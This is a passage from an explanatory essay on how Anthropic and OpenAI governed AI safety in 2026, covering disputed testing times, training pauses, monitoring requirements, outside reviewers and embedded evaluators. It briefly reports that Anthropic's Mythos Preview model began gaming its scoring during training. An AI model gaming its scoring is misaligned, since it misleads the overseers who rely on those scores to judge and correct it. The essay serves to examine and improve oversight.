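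Both sides could be right about the testing time. Automated tests can finish overnight, so fewer days need not mean fewer tests, but faster tests do not help with problems that take people a long time to find. The employees who talk to reporters may be the most worried, and company spokespeople have an obvious reason to reassure. None of these accounts includes evidence that would settle the matter, such as a list of the tests staff planned and those they completed before launch.

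Another dispute concerns the people who do the assessments. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the assessors moved into product teams, they might understand the models better but would probably answer to managers with release dates to meet. Their place in the company would matter less if someone outside those teams set their pay and could hear their objections.

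The companies' pauses are better evidence of their priorities than their statements, because a company gives something up when it stops work.

| What the company held back in 2026 | For how long | What had to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: wide internal use of Mythos Preview | 24 hours | A successful alignment review |
| Anthropic: changes to training environments | About a month | A rebuilt system and repaired environments |
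| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments, after the July incidents | Several weeks, longer for some | A new monitor or a manual review |

In February Anthropic also discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began to game its scoring. From April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. An exit criterion can protect a hold better than a fixed end date, because work doesn't resume just because time has passed. But a vague criterion can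 keep people waiting indefinitely, so someone has to define it before the hold begins.

These pauses show that both companies will accept substantial delays, but not that an approver at either one can refuse an ambiguous request the evening before a launch. Most of the summer's pauses followed a breach or an alarming test result, when stopping was easier to defend. NASA, too, had stopped shuttle flights for obvious dangers but not for ambiguous ones. The February hold and the April freeze are more encouraging because they came before the summer's incidents.

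Some of the strongest restraint went beyond the written rules. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking abilities, but noted that its scaling policy had not required this. On 30 November the company's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). A CEO can respond to dangers that no rule anticipated, but can also reverse the decision when a competitor releases something better, unless the company states the conditions for resuming releases.

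In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that commercial pressure towards lower standards is "very real", although he thinks that competition for talent and customers can also raise them. He says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Many Anthropic employees and some of its leaders have signed a letter asking for more coordination across the industry on the pace of development. Their support suggests that they do not expect individual companies' rules to withstand competition for long.

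Outside reviewers have gained more access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident and published their own report on the same day as OpenAI's. At the end of August, Anthropic said it planned to work with METR on an independent review of its incidents. By late October, METR was also raising questions about the methods behind risk reports, a subject Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Publicly questioning a company's methods shows at least some independence from it.

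Reviews of an incident come too late to change the decisions that led to it. Anthropic has therefore begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could see a test result or a dismissed alert while there is still time to act, and they would not need weeks to learn the case, as outside reviewers usually do. But they may come to share the assumptions of the people they work beside. They also have no power under the July policy to stop a release, so their influence depends on what they can publish and on whether the board and the trust hear from them before the company decides.
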